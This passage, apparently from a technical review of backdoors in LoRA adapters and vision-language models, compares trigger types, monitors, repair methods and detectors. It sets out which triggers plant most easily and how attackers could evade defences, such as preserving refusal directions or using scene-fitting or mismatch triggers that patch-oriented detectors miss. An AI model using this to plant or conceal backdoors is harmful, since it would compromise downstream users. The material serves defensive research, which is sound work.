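| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.012 (one adapter) | 0.168 to 0.603 (three adapters) |

The threshold probably carried over to other models because the statistic measures changes in the filter's answers. A good filter of any size or architecture should rarely change its answer because of an irrelevant phrase, so clean adapters score near zero on every model, whereas weight sizes have no such shared baseline.

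Luck also helped the detector on Llama. The backdoor responded to the short, common word at the start of the trigger, and nine of the 25 phrases in the test without the series began with the same token. Removing the series therefore barely changed the gap.

The evidence that the threshold avoids false alarms is weak, since it comes from one clean adapter on each new model. The original four clean adapters add little, because even with no false alarms among them, the true false positive rate could be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. The threshold is also so low that a clean adapter would exceed it by mislabelling two of the 60 injections after one phrase and none after any other. In the experiment with the second trigger, the clean adapter exceeded it, scoring 0.031 on the full set of phrases. The preprint doesn't mention that this would have been a false alarm.

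The task may also have led clean adapters to make unusually few errors. A clean filter mislabelled five of the 60 injections when they had no added phrase, but only one when they followed the trigger phrase. An odd phrase at the start of a message may have made the filter more likely to label it an injection. On another task, a clean adapter's ordinary mistakes could push its average above 0.8%. A filter with two labels also has only one possible wrong answer, whereas to test a model that writes free text, a user would have to guess the attacker's output as well as the trigger.

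### Searching for phrases automatically

A search could reduce the need to guess. Lelle tried a simplified version of Neural Cleanse, an older method that looks for inputs that push a model towards one answer. The search starts from 64 random six-token phrases and changes one token at a time, keeping changes that move the filter further towards "benign". The resulting score perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones, but a random score would do so one time in 20.

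The search may have passed a harder test than Lelle suggests. Lelle calls the test easy, saying the backdoors were at full strength, but the three adapters were each trained with 15 poisoned examples, and such adapters averaged only 31% attack success in the main experiments.

The same detail may explain why another method, STRIP, failed. STRIP adds random harmless text to a message that contains the trigger and checks whether the answer changes. A strong backdoor should keep the answer the same. In Lelle's test, the backdoored filters changed their answers more than the clean ones did, so the AUROC was 0. Lelle attributes this to the task, but a backdoor that works only a third of the time should also give inconsistent answers. STRIP also needs messages that contain the trigger, so it can't help someone check an adapter before using it.

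Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that tests that run the model are impractical for screening thousands of adapters when the trigger is unknown. Lelle's test needs 21 × 60 = 1,260 answers of a few tokens each per adapter, so 10,000 adapters would need 12.6 million. A large platform could probably run that many. The unknown trigger is the more serious problem, because more computing power helps only if the search reaches phrases near the trigger.

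### Blocking the trigger while the adapter runs

A defender can also try to catch the trigger when an attacker uses it. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each prompt before the model answers and rejects those that cause unusual activity inside the adapter. The monitor uses the output of A, the first adapter matrix that the input reaches.

For each place in the model where the adapter has a correction, the monitor measures the size of A's output at every token in the prompt. If M is the largest size and m the average, the score is

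s = M × ln(1 + M/m)

The score s is high when the output is large and concentrated on a few tokens. If the output has size 1 at all 20 tokens in a prompt, s is 0.69. If the size at one token is 4 instead, s rises to 6.0.

Before the adapter goes into use, the monitor calculates these scores for 40 ordinary prompts and keeps the 5% of places where the score varies least, because a spike is easiest to notice there. It then puts the scores from those places on a common scale, averages them and rejects any prompt whose average is far above normal. The monitor needs no examples of backdoors and leaves the adapter unchanged.

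Obidov and colleagues tested it on 75 adapters for five base models, with backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or write negative comments. It rejected 98.5% of prompts with a trigger. The choice of places mattered, since it caught 81.2% when monitoring all of them and 54.9% when monitoring a random 5%.

The monitor also rejected 3.4% of ordinary prompts, or about 34 in 1,000, although its threshold would reject only about one in 1,000 if scores followed a normal distribution. The 40 prompts used to set the threshold may be too few or too unlike the test prompts.

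All the triggers were words or short phrases, which suit a method that looks for spikes at individual tokens. A trigger spread over a whole text, such as biblical style, might not cause a spike. Obidov and colleagues did not test the monitor on models that take images, which they leave to future work, or on adapters trained to evade it.

They also argue that merging an adapter into its base model dilutes the backdoor's signal. This is plausible, because the base model's output W₀x is usually much larger than the adapter's contribution BAx, and the monitor can no longer measure the two separately. But their evidence is that three other detectors did worse, and those detectors don't measure this signal. ONION looks for words that make the prompt less fluent and does not use the suspect model. BEAT and ConfGuard examine the model's answers, which merging does not change except through rounding.

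A proper test would apply the same spike score to an adapter before and after merging. In the closest reported comparison, detection fell from 98.5% on A's output to 92.3% on the output of B, the next step in the adapter. Anyone with the original base model can undo the merging.

### Repair by further training

Repair is meant to remove the backdoor while keeping the adapter's useful skill. Sun and colleagues compared three methods on one backdoored adapter for classifying film reviews. Clean fine-tuning continues training on correct examples. Fine-mixing also trains on correct examples, but blends the suspect weights with the original model's weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

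| Method | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2% | 96.1% |
| DPO | 0% | 64.6% |

(The paper's text gives fine-mixing an accuracy of 93.9%, but in its table that figure belongs to clean fine-tuning.)

Fine-mixing did best overall, leaving the attack success rate only 2.6 points above the 4.6% measured without an attack. Evenly averaging the adapted weights, W₀ + BA, with the original weights, W₀, gives W₀ + ½BA. This weakens everything the adapter learned, and training on clean examples then restores only the useful part. DPO's 0% attack success rate is below the no-attack baseline, and its accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It may have made the model avoid the attacker's answer in general.

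These results are better than Luong and Chen's work on backdoored base models might suggest, presumably because here the training could change the weights that held the backdoor. But clean fine-tuning did not reduce attack success in the *LoRA-Patch* experiments, where adapters for solving mathematics problems had backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. Average attack success on Llama-3-8B was 76.8% before further training on 300 clean mathematics problems and 78.4% after. Mathematics problems don't train the model to handle harmful requests, so they may have put little pressure on the backdoor, whereas film reviews train the same decision that the film-review backdoor changes.

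Obidov and colleagues found another problem when they fine-tuned their adapters on clean data. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Base model | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 85.9% | 10.1% | 24.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.5% | 51.9% | 2.6% | 51.9% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 86.5% | 40.4% | 4.0% | 38.4% |
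| Vicuna-13B | 87.9% | 2.2% | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.9% | 41.4% | 3.0% | 37.6% |

The repair removed the backdoor from Llama-3-8B in the narrow sense that the trigger no longer made any difference, but the model now complied with half of all harmful requests, with or without it. This made the model much more dangerous in ordinary use, even though the attack success rate alone would suggest a partial improvement. Fine-tuning worked better on the backdoors that produced negative comments, leaving attack success below 2% on all five models.

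Most other repairs in this comparison barely worked. Besides fine-tuning, Obidov and colleagues tried six, including pruning, lower numerical precision and changes to how the model picks its words. Attack success averaged 91.2% with these six and 97.4% without any defence. One of the six, CROW, trains a model to keep its internal features consistent from layer to layer. It also did little in the *LoRA-Patch* experiments, where it reduced average attack success on Llama-3-8B only from 76.8% to 74.6%.

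### Steering a model back towards refusal

*LoRA-Patch* changes the model's internal features as the model generates text, without changing its weights. It uses a refusal direction, which is a layer's average features on harmful prompts minus its average features on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the features makes a model more likely to refuse.

The method calculates the direction for the trusted base model and again with the suspect adapter loaded. Let b be the base model's direction, scaled to length 1, and let o be the part of the other direction that is perpendicular to b, also scaled to length 1. In each of the last eight layers, the patch replaces the features h with

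h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Most of the push is towards the base model's way of refusing, and the second term adjusts for how the adapter has changed it. The patch takes about 15 seconds to prepare. The table gives averages over five attacks.

| Base model | Attack success, mathematics adapters | Accuracy, mathematics adapters | Attack success, common-sense adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% → 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% | 73.5% → 42.0% |
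| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% → 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 75.4% → 60.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% → 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% | 78.6% → 71.1% |

The patch helped much more than fine-tuning, pruning or CROW, but left many backdoors working. It may work better than the main results suggest, because the harmless prompts in those tests were mathematics problems. With general instructions as the harmless prompts, average attack success on Llama-3-8B fell to 22.8%, and accuracy was slightly higher.

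The method's effects depend on which layers it steers. Steering the middle layers of Llama-3-8B stopped the attacks but reduced accuracy in mathematics to zero. An attacker can also weaken the defence by training an adapter to keep the base model's refusal directions. In tests on such adapters, the patch reduced average attack success only from 79% to 62%, compared with 79% to 35% for ordinary backdoored adapters.

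All the backdoors in these tests made the model comply with harmful requests, so a general push towards refusal would lower the measured attack success even if it did nothing specific to the backdoor. The results don't include how often the patched models refuse harmless requests outside the two tasks. Steering towards refusal also has no obvious use against a backdoor that inserts a company's name or makes a filter answer "benign".

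### Whether repair can replace detection

If repair reliably removed backdoors with little loss of accuracy, users could apply it to every downloaded adapter without first checking which ones have backdoors. Fine-mixing comes closest, losing less than one point of accuracy, but the evidence comes from a single adapter. It also needs clean examples of the task, and a user with enough of them could train a new adapter on the trusted base model instead.

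Checking the repair is harder still. The researchers could measure what remained of each backdoor because they knew the trigger, but an ordinary user would see only clean accuracy, which was also high before the repair. The attacker can test the repaired model with the real trigger, and could keep trying different messages if even a small share still activated the backdoor. If a detector finds the backdoor, the user can discard the adapter instead of repairing it, and a platform can remove it and check the publisher's other uploads.

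Blocking prompts may eventually connect the two approaches. Obidov and colleagues suggest hiding one word of a rejected prompt at a time to see which one causes the spike, but have not tested this. If it worked, the user would have a candidate trigger to try on the adapter directly, and could check whether a repair had removed the response. The user would first have to separate real triggers from ordinary prompts that the monitor rejects by mistake, and would learn nothing until an attacker had used the trigger at least once.

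## Experiments comparing pixel patches with semantic triggers in vision-language models

Small pixel patches are among the harder triggers to plant in a vision-language model. With a few hundred poisoned examples, they have often failed completely, while a mismatch between a picture and a question about it has worked more than 90% of the time. This contrast is not clear-cut, because patches can work well with more poisoned data and the mismatches were tested under easier conditions. There is much less evidence about objects that belong in the scene, which are the semantic triggers people would find hardest to notice.

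### Patches, blended images and text

*BackdoorVLM*, published in November 2025, compares 12 attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Three attacks put the trigger in the text, five in the image and four in both. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the language model and the connector in full, kept the image encoder frozen and poisoned about 1% of the training data. The table gives attack success on LLaVA for one text trigger and two image triggers. The blended trigger mixes a second picture into the whole image.

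| Attacker's output | Text | Blended image | Small patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 100% | 97.3% | 0% |
| Unwanted text after a normal answer | 100% | 93.5% | 0% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 99.7% | 95.4% | 32.3% |
| One concept replaced by another | 73.0% | 70.2% | 17.1% |
| Description of a different image | 98.4% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

Even the two larger figures for the patch come mostly from behavior the models also showed without it. With no patch, the same models complied with 26.1% of harmful requests and replaced the concept 11.2% of the time, so the patch added only about six percentage points in each case.

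How well image triggers worked also depended more on the model. On Qwen, the text trigger produced a refusal 99.9% of the time, the blended image 64.3% and the patch 5.2%. The researchers think models learn large changes to an image more easily than small ones. Heatmaps for two photographs are consistent with this, showing the backdoored model's attention focused on the patch but spread widely over the blended image. Part of a blended image may therefore be enough to activate the backdoor.

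With the encoder still frozen, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% made the patch produce a refusal 99.3% of the time. The frozen encoder must therefore pass on enough information about the patch for the language model to detect it, so freezing it does not explain why the patch failed at 1%. At that rate, there were apparently too few poisoned examples for the model to learn to use the information.

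Attacks with a trigger in both the text and the image relied mostly on the text. In one such attack on LLaVA, the text part alone produced a refusal every time and the image part alone never did. The image contributed more when the attacker aimed to replace a concept. In another attack, the success rate was 47.7% with the text part, 8.3% with the image part and 62.5% with both. A trigger split between text and image can work like an ordinary text trigger because training may never force the model to use the image.

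### The same patch under LoRA

The researchers repeated the 5% experiment with LoRA. The table shows how often the patch worked.

| Attacker's output | Full training, language model and connector | LoRA, language model and connector | LoRA, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 99.3% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Unwanted text after a normal answer | 95.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 97.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
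| One concept replaced by another | 64.8% | 82.3% | 21.1% |
| Description of a different image | 59.5% | 93.6% | 99.9% |

Training the language model and connector with LoRA produced a stronger backdoor than full training for all five outputs, while the score for answering ordinary questions about images fell by only about one point. This doesn't show that LoRA is generally more vulnerable, because the researchers note that each training method needs its own settings. The one weak result, for concept replacement with LoRA on the whole model, is unexplained. Adapters for image-generation models can also carry backdoors. *When LoRA Betrays* (CVPR 2026) reports one that worked 99.8% of the time.

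### A mismatch as the trigger

A mismatch trigger can't be reduced to its text in the same way, because the same words are harmless with a different picture. Zhong and colleagues tested such triggers in June 2025 with an attack they call BadSem. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for LLaVA-1.5-7B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and two sizes of Qwen2-VL. Each adapter's training set had 5,000 clean examples from either VQAv2 or GQA, which are collections of questions about photographs, plus 250 poisoned examples (5% of the clean number).

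The mismatch was in either a colour or an object, as when a question mentions a dog and the picture shows a cat. It could come from changing either the question or the picture. The attacker's output was a single fixed word, "bomb". The table gives the lowest and highest attack success across the four models and two collections.

| Trigger | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Colour mismatch, question changed | 99.7% | 100% |
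| Object mismatch, question changed | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Colour mismatch, picture changed | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| Object mismatch, picture changed | 91.0% | 98.4% |
| Special word in the question | 100% | 100% |
| Blended image | 97.7% | 100% |
| Question in biblical style | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Patch in a random place | 0.2% | 90.4% |
| Patch always in the same corner | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The mismatches worked about as well as a special word or a blended image, and far better than the corner patch. The backdoored adapters' accuracy on ordinary questions was at most 1.5 points below that of adapters trained on clean data. The attack's average success rate is above 98% according to the paper's abstract, but the 32 success rates in the main results average 97.6%.

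Not all semantic triggers are easy to learn. Biblical style did much worse than the mismatches, and Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because changing the style of a short, neutral question barely changes its meaning.

### Whether patches are really so weak

The randomly placed patch worked 79% to 90% of the time on Llama Vision with both datasets and on the larger Qwen model with VQAv2, but almost never in the other five combinations of model and dataset. Zhong and colleagues call this a slight improvement over the corner patch, which greatly understates it. The result is also puzzling, because a patch that is always in the same place should be easier to learn.

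They suspect that the image encoder represents a picture almost identically with or without a corner patch. But *BackdoorVLM* reports 99.5% success for a patch on the same LLaVA model, also with LoRA and a nominal poisoning rate of 5%.

The number of poisoned examples may explain the difference. *BackdoorVLM* uses about 20,000 clean examples, so 5% is about 1,000 poisoned examples and 1% is about 200. In LLaVA, the patches failed with 200 to 250 poisoned examples and succeeded with 1,000. The studies also differ in their patches and training settings, so this explanation isn't certain. If it is right, the percentage of poisoned examples alone is a poor guide to how easily a model can learn a trigger.

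Mismatches seem to need fewer poisoned examples than a corner patch. At a 1% poisoning rate, or 50 examples, they worked between 44% and 99.7% of the time on Llama Vision and the larger Qwen model. Changes to the question were again more effective than changes to the picture.

However, the scoring favoured the mismatches. Each test item came with several possible mismatches, such as the same question with different wrong colours, and the attack counted as successful if any of them produced the attacker's word. A patch presumably had one attempt per item. Suppose an item has five mismatches and each works half the time, independently of the others. At least one will then work with probability

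1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Real attempts on the same picture are unlikely to be independent, so the effect should be smaller than this. A reported success rate of 97% could still reflect a much lower rate for each individual mismatch. Zhong and colleagues also define a stricter measure that counts every attempt, but they show it only in graphs, and only for colour mismatches on one collection.

Results from single training runs could also be misleading. With the larger Qwen model and a 5% poisoning rate, the object-mismatch trigger in the question succeeded 47% of the time with 50 poisoned examples, 36% with 150 and 99.9% with 250. When the clean training set was five times as large, 50 poisoned examples produced a 95% success rate. Lelle found similar variation between text backdoors trained on the same number of poisoned examples. Small differences between triggers are therefore hard to interpret.

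### What the adapters had learned to detect

If an adapter has learned to detect a mismatch, it should behave normally when the same words match the picture. Zhong and colleagues checked this at a lower poisoning rate of 2%. With object backdoors, the attacker's word appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to matching questions in 14 of 16 tests, and in at most 1.1% in the other two. With colour backdoors, it appeared in up to 6.8% of LLaVA's answers to matching questions.

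A rate of 6.8% means that about one ordinary colour question in 15 gets the answer "bomb", which users would soon notice. Raising the poisoning rate can also make false activations more common. At a 5% poisoning rate, the one used for the attack success rates in the table, object backdoors activated falsely up to 2.0% of the time on the two models with published figures. The best attack success rates and the lowest false activation rates therefore come from different adapters.

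These low rates rule out a simple response to words such as "dog" or "red", but adapters trained on edited pictures may still have learned to recognise traces of the editing. The supposed semantic trigger would then be a pixel trigger.

To test this possibility, Zhong and colleagues took adapters trained on edited pictures and tested them on unedited pictures with altered questions, then did the reverse. Object backdoors still worked 77% to 99.6% of the time. These adapters must have learned something about the disagreement between picture and question, because the editing traces were absent from the first test and new to the adapters in the second. The evidence is more mixed for colour backdoors, which worked 40% to 99% of the time after the switch.

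The backdoors responded mainly to the type of mismatch they were trained on. Adapters trained on colour mismatches rarely reacted to object mismatches, and vice versa, with success rates between 1% and 21%. Testing a suspect adapter with wrong objects would therefore probably miss a backdoor triggered by wrong colours.

### Attempts to stop mismatch backdoors

Zhong and colleagues tried two defences on the adapters with 5% poisoning. One was further LoRA training on 500 clean examples, and the other was a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's question. The prompt told the model to explain the problem when a question made no sense, rather than give a wrong answer. The table shows average attack success over the four models and two collections.

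| Trigger | No defence | System prompt | Clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour mismatch, question changed | 99.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Colour mismatch, picture changed | 95.7% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Object mismatch, question changed | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Object mismatch, picture changed | 95.1% | 96.0% | 91.7% |

(The row labels in the paper's table of defences don't match its main results, so the labels here follow the success rates without a defence.)

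The system prompt never reduced attack success by more than 0.3 points and usually raised it slightly, even though it was about exactly the kind of question that activated the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning helped most against object mismatches in LLaVA, where it lowered attack success from 91.0% to 80.9%.

Fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor more than these figures show. With five independent mismatches per item, cutting each one's success rate from 90% to 50% would lower the reported rate only from almost 100% to 97%. The test is good evidence that an attacker with several attempts would still succeed, but it is a poor measure of how much the backdoor weakened.

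The result also doesn't mean that mismatch backdoors resist repair better than others. Sun and colleagues largely removed a film-review backdoor with clean fine-tuning, but other text backdoors survived it almost unchanged. Zhong and colleagues did not test their two defences on the patch or the special word. Ordinary questions about photographs usually match the picture, so the 500 clean examples probably gave the model little practice answering mismatched questions correctly.

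Zhong and colleagues argue that backdoor scanners would probably detect fixed patterns and particular words, and that a mismatch is stealthier. However, they did not run any detector on their own backdoors or on the patches. *BackdoorVLM* contains no tests of detectors either, so the claim that mismatch triggers are harder to detect is untested in both papers.

### A word trigger moved into the image

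Another set of experiments tested whether a backdoor planted through text also activates when the same trigger comes through the image. Most vision-language models process image and word vectors as one sequence, so they might react to the trigger's vector wherever it appears.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Under the Skin*. They planted backdoors in 14 models using rank-8 LoRA and text-only data, with four text triggers and four kinds of output. They then gave each model a plain black image and a question without the trigger, replaced 10% of the image's vectors with copies of the trigger's vectors, and counted how often the attacker's output appeared. The table shows results for some of the models when the attacker's output was a refusal, averaged over the four triggers.

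| Model | No trigger | Trigger vectors among the image vectors | Trigger in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.5% | 89.0% | 100% |
| InternVL-3 2B | 21.1% | 84.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 4.0% | 44.9% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3.5% | 15.8% | 99.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 5.3% | 8.8% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 5.9% | 5.9% | 80.6% |

In the 13 models where image and word vectors share one sequence, the average refusal rate rose from 12.7% to 45.5%. Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses cross-attention to keep the two separate, showed no change. It also showed none in tests with real photographs, even when Wang and colleagues replaced 90% of the image vectors. They suggest that separating image and word vectors this way could be a defence, but one model is weak evidence for this.

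These results support a limited version of the hypothesis that a vector's content matters more than its position or whether it came from text or an image. The best example is Gemma-3 4B, where a single vector among those of a real photograph raised refusals from 0% to 99% for one trigger, but by only 0 to 2 percentage points for the other three. If content alone mattered, the trigger should have worked about as well among the image vectors as in the text, and in most models it did not.

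The paper also reports that moving the trigger into the image can make an attack up to 330% more effective. That figure appears to come from one backdoor in Gemma-3 4B that made the model insult users. The text trigger worked on only 18.5% of photographs, compared with 80% for the vectors, so the percentage increase is large largely because the baseline was low.

Only an experimenter can copy vectors inside a model. Wang and colleagues also searched for real images with the same effect, and found some for five of the eight models they tried. The search worked for as few as 4% of the photographs in some models and for all of them in another. The images it found were photographs with small changes to their pixels, not pictures of an everyday object with the same meaning as the trigger word.

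Wang and colleagues call the content of a vector its meaning, but they tested copies of the trigger's own vectors, which limits what their study can show about semantic triggers. The word "umbrella" and a photograph of an umbrella have related meanings but different vectors, so a backdoor trained on the word might not respond to the photograph. Lelle's adapters often responded to a particular token and ignored other phrases with a similar meaning.

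In the same experiments, some of the text-trained backdoors activated on nearly any photograph, which makes them easier for defenders to detect. Whichever of the four triggers it had been trained on, InternVL-3 14B refused every request to describe an ordinary photograph, even when no trigger was present. An adapter like that would fail the simplest test with images. An attacker could probably avoid this by including clean images in the training data, but a publisher who had tested the adapter only on text might not know about the problem.

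### Objects that belong in the scene

Unlike a mismatch trigger, an umbrella over a picnic table is entirely in the image and involves no error. The mismatch experiments provide some indirect evidence about such triggers, because they show that information about common objects and colours reaches the language model and that a LoRA adapter can link it to an attacker's output. But part of every mismatch was in the text, so these experiments don't show how easily an adapter would learn to respond to the object alone. Patches and blended images are also image-only triggers, but their pixels don't vary between images as an umbrella's do.

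*BEAT* (2025) tested real objects as triggers in vision-language models that control embodied agents, which perceive their surroundings through images and plan actions. When the object came into view, the agent began a series of steps that the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time. It also worked when the object was in places that had not appeared in training, so the model had learned more than a fixed position in the image.

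According to the paper, object triggers are hard to plant reliably because their appearance changes with viewpoint and lighting. When there was little poisoned data, a training method designed for this problem made activation up to 39% more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning did. This suggests that an attacker who can only poison an honest trainer's data might get a weaker backdoor than a malicious publisher who controls the training.

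The 80% figure is lower than all of Zhong and colleagues' main results for mismatches, but the two studies aren't comparable because they used different models and tasks. Carrying out several correct actions is also harder than writing one word, so an agent may fail even if it has recognised the trigger.

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses objects already present in natural photographs, such as a dog or a car, as triggers, so the attacker adds nothing to the image. It argues that defences that inspect the input cannot detect such a trigger. This is plausible for a defence that looks for foreign pixels, because there are none. It is less convincing for one that compares the model's answers across many ordinary photographs, since a common object would activate the backdoor in some of them. An attacker could reduce the risk of detection by choosing a rarer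 object, but fewer natural photographs could then activate the backdoor.

Researchers have also tried physical triggers in driving models. *BackdoorVLM* lists one such attack, BadVLMDriver, but does not include it among the 12 it tests, so the benchmark's patch results can't be compared with results for a real object on the same model. Zhong and colleagues did compare a patch with a semantic trigger on the same models and with the same amount of poisoned data, but the only semantic trigger they tested was a mismatch. The experiments on objects that fit the scene differ in the model, the task and the attacker's output as well as the trigger. They show that such backdoors are possible, but not whether they are easier or harder to plant than patch backdoors.

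## Why detectors built for patches miss semantic triggers, and what the tests show

Researchers designed most image-backdoor detectors to find patches, which are small, fixed and out of place. A semantic trigger can be an ordinary object, such as an umbrella at a picnic, which varies in appearance and fits the scene. It can also be a mismatch between an image and a question, which has no location in the image. There are therefore good reasons to expect many detectors to miss semantic triggers, but there is almost no direct evidence. Tests of the main defences for vision-language models used patches, blended images and other changes to pixels, plus a few text triggers. Detectors are also likely to differ in which semantic triggers they miss, with some catching an object that fits the scene but not a mismatch.

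### Reconstructing the trigger

Some detectors try to rebuild the trigger from the model. The classic example is Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method that Lelle adapted for text, which *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists among the basic defences. For each label t that a classifier can give, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that says where to put it. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and the altered image is

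x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

so a mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it. The search minimises

average loss on x′ for label t + λ|m|

where |m| is the sum of the mask's values and λ sets how much its size matters. The loss is low if the pattern makes the classifier answer t on nearly every image, and the second term is low if the pattern covers few pixels. A clean classifier needs a large pattern for every label. If one label needs only a tiny pattern, that label probably has a backdoor.

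A semantically aligned trigger has no single pattern to find. The search might still succeed by painting an object such as an umbrella onto every image, since the object backdoors in *BEAT* worked in places that had not appeared in training. But the painted object would have to be large enough for the image encoder to recognise, so the mask might no longer look unusually small.

The assumption fails more completely for a mismatch trigger, because a pattern that disagrees with one question may agree with the next. The search could cover the whole picture with something unrelated to any question, but that needs the largest possible mask, which the second term is meant to prevent. Both kinds of trigger are also harder to find in vision-language models, because these models write free text and so have no list of labels to go through.

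### Why neither half reveals a mismatch

A hypothetical training set of 1,000 questions about red or blue objects shows what a detector needs to find a mismatch. In 950 examples, the colour in the question matches the object. In the other 50, the colours differ and the answer is the one the attacker chose.

| | Question says "red" | Question says "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Red object | 475 clean | 25 poisoned |
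| Blue object | 25 poisoned | 475 clean |

Of the 500 images with a red object, 25 (5%) are poisoned. The share is the same for images with a blue object, for questions that say "red", for questions that say "blue", and for the whole data set. Checking only the image's colour or only the question's therefore does not help a defender find the poisoned examples. Checking both together finds all 50 and no others.

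The image or the text alone can reveal a little about which examples are poisoned if the attacker doesn't balance the colors. Suppose all 50 poisoned examples pair a blue object with the word "red". Then 9.5% of blue objects come from poisoned examples, and no red objects do. A defender who noticed this would still have to discard the 475 clean examples with blue objects to remove the 50 poisoned ones. Edited pictures could also expose the attack, since a check of the image alone might detect traces of the editing.

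A trusted vision-language model could check whether each picture contains what its paired question mentions. Zhong and colleagues used such a model to confirm that their mismatches were real, but did not test it as a defence. This check would raise false alarms on real data, because people often ask about things that are not in the picture ("Is there a dog?"). An honest trainer could tolerate losing some of those examples, but a service that rejected every such question from users would be much less useful.

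Checking images with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, takes less work but may be too coarse. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), which studied poisoned training data for models that generate images, used CLIP to compare clean pictures with versions edited to include an attacker's symbol. Both sets got nearly identical scores for the symbol's name. The symbol was the attacker's intended output, not the trigger, but a trigger such as one wrong colour in a busy photograph is a similarly small change.

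### Changing the question and watching the answer

STRIP, which Lelle tried on text, assumes that a trigger controls the answer whatever else is mixed into the input. The trigger doesn't have to be small or out of place in the scene, so in principle STRIP could catch an object trigger that remains recognisable after the mixing. If the trigger is a mismatch, the added material may remove it, and the answer would then change as it does in a clean model.

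Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, presented at the AAAI conference, apply a similar idea to the question. Their detector, Trap on Text, keeps the image and replaces every token of the question with a random one. It then compares the answers to the original and the scrambled question:

1. If the answers share a phrase of at least a set length, the input is suspicious.
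2. For a suspicious input, the detector measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for each next token, averaged over the answer. An honest model becomes less certain when the question turns into nonsense. If the average barely changes, the detector treats the input as triggered.

The team tested the detector on LoRA-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B with two sets of multiple-choice questions, ScienceQA and IconQA. One training example in ten carried the trigger, which was either a patch or a blended image, and the attacker's target output was a sentence refusing to answer. Across the eight combinations of model, data set and trigger, attack success was between 91.2% and 100% without the detector and at most 0.3% with it. Clean accuracy stayed the same. Three older defences that try to clean the image left attack success between 69% and almost 100%.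 They would also be poorly suited to a semantic trigger such as an umbrella, because a good image cleaner preserves the picture's content.

The task may have made detection easy. The team's earlier prompts for these two data sets asked for a single letter. If the format was the same here, normal answers were too short to share a phrase, and a rule that rejected every full sentence would have done about as well. The detector still worked when the attacker trained the model on several paraphrases of the refusal, reducing attack success from 97.7% to 3.8% for the patch and from 99.3% to 4.5% for the blended image.

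Rong and colleagues also tested a trigger that combined a patch with the unrelated word "banana" in the question. This backdoor worked only 32% of the time without the detector and 4.5% with it. But the detector scrambles the question, which also removes "banana". If the backdoor had required both parts, the model's answer should have changed and the detector should have missed the attack. In most of the cases the detector caught, the model was probably responding to the patch alone, so the experiment is weak evidence about triggers that depend on both image and text.

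The paper's formal definition of an attack requires the model to give the attacker's answer to every possible question. A backdoor triggered by any umbrella in the picture would meet that requirement, and Trap on Text might well detect it. A mismatch backdoor would not meet it, because its trigger depends on the question as well as the picture. For example, the model gives the attacker's word when the picture shows a cat and the question mentions a dog. Once the question is scrambled, it no longer mentions a dog, so the model should behave like a clean one unless it also treats nonsense as a mismatch. Rong and colleagues tested neither kind of semantic trigger.

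### Looking for unusual attention or unusual examples

An honest trainer can also search the training data for poisoned examples. Spectral signatures, a 2018 method, looks for examples whose internal features stand out from the rest along some direction. If the trigger is aligned, a poisoned picnic photograph may have features similar to those of any other photograph with an umbrella. If the trigger is a mismatch between image and text, the features of each can be ordinary, though features from later in the model, where the two are combined, might still stand out.

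*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention instead. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model.) Its method, BYE, first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, then runs it on each training example and records how the first token of the answer spreads its attention over the parts of the image. In a model with a patch backdoor, the attention on poisoned images concentrates on the patch, which lowers its entropy. BYE uses only the layers where entropy clearly separates the examples into two groups, discards the group with low entropy and trains again on the rest.

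This suits patches because entropy is lower when attention is concentrated on fewer tokens. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 parts, each with its own token. If attention is spread evenly over n tokens and is zero elsewhere, its entropy is ln n.

| Where the attention goes | Tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A patch of the size used in the tests | About 4 | 1.4 |
| An umbrella filling a tenth of the image | About 58 | 4.1 |
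| The whole image | 576 | 6.4 |

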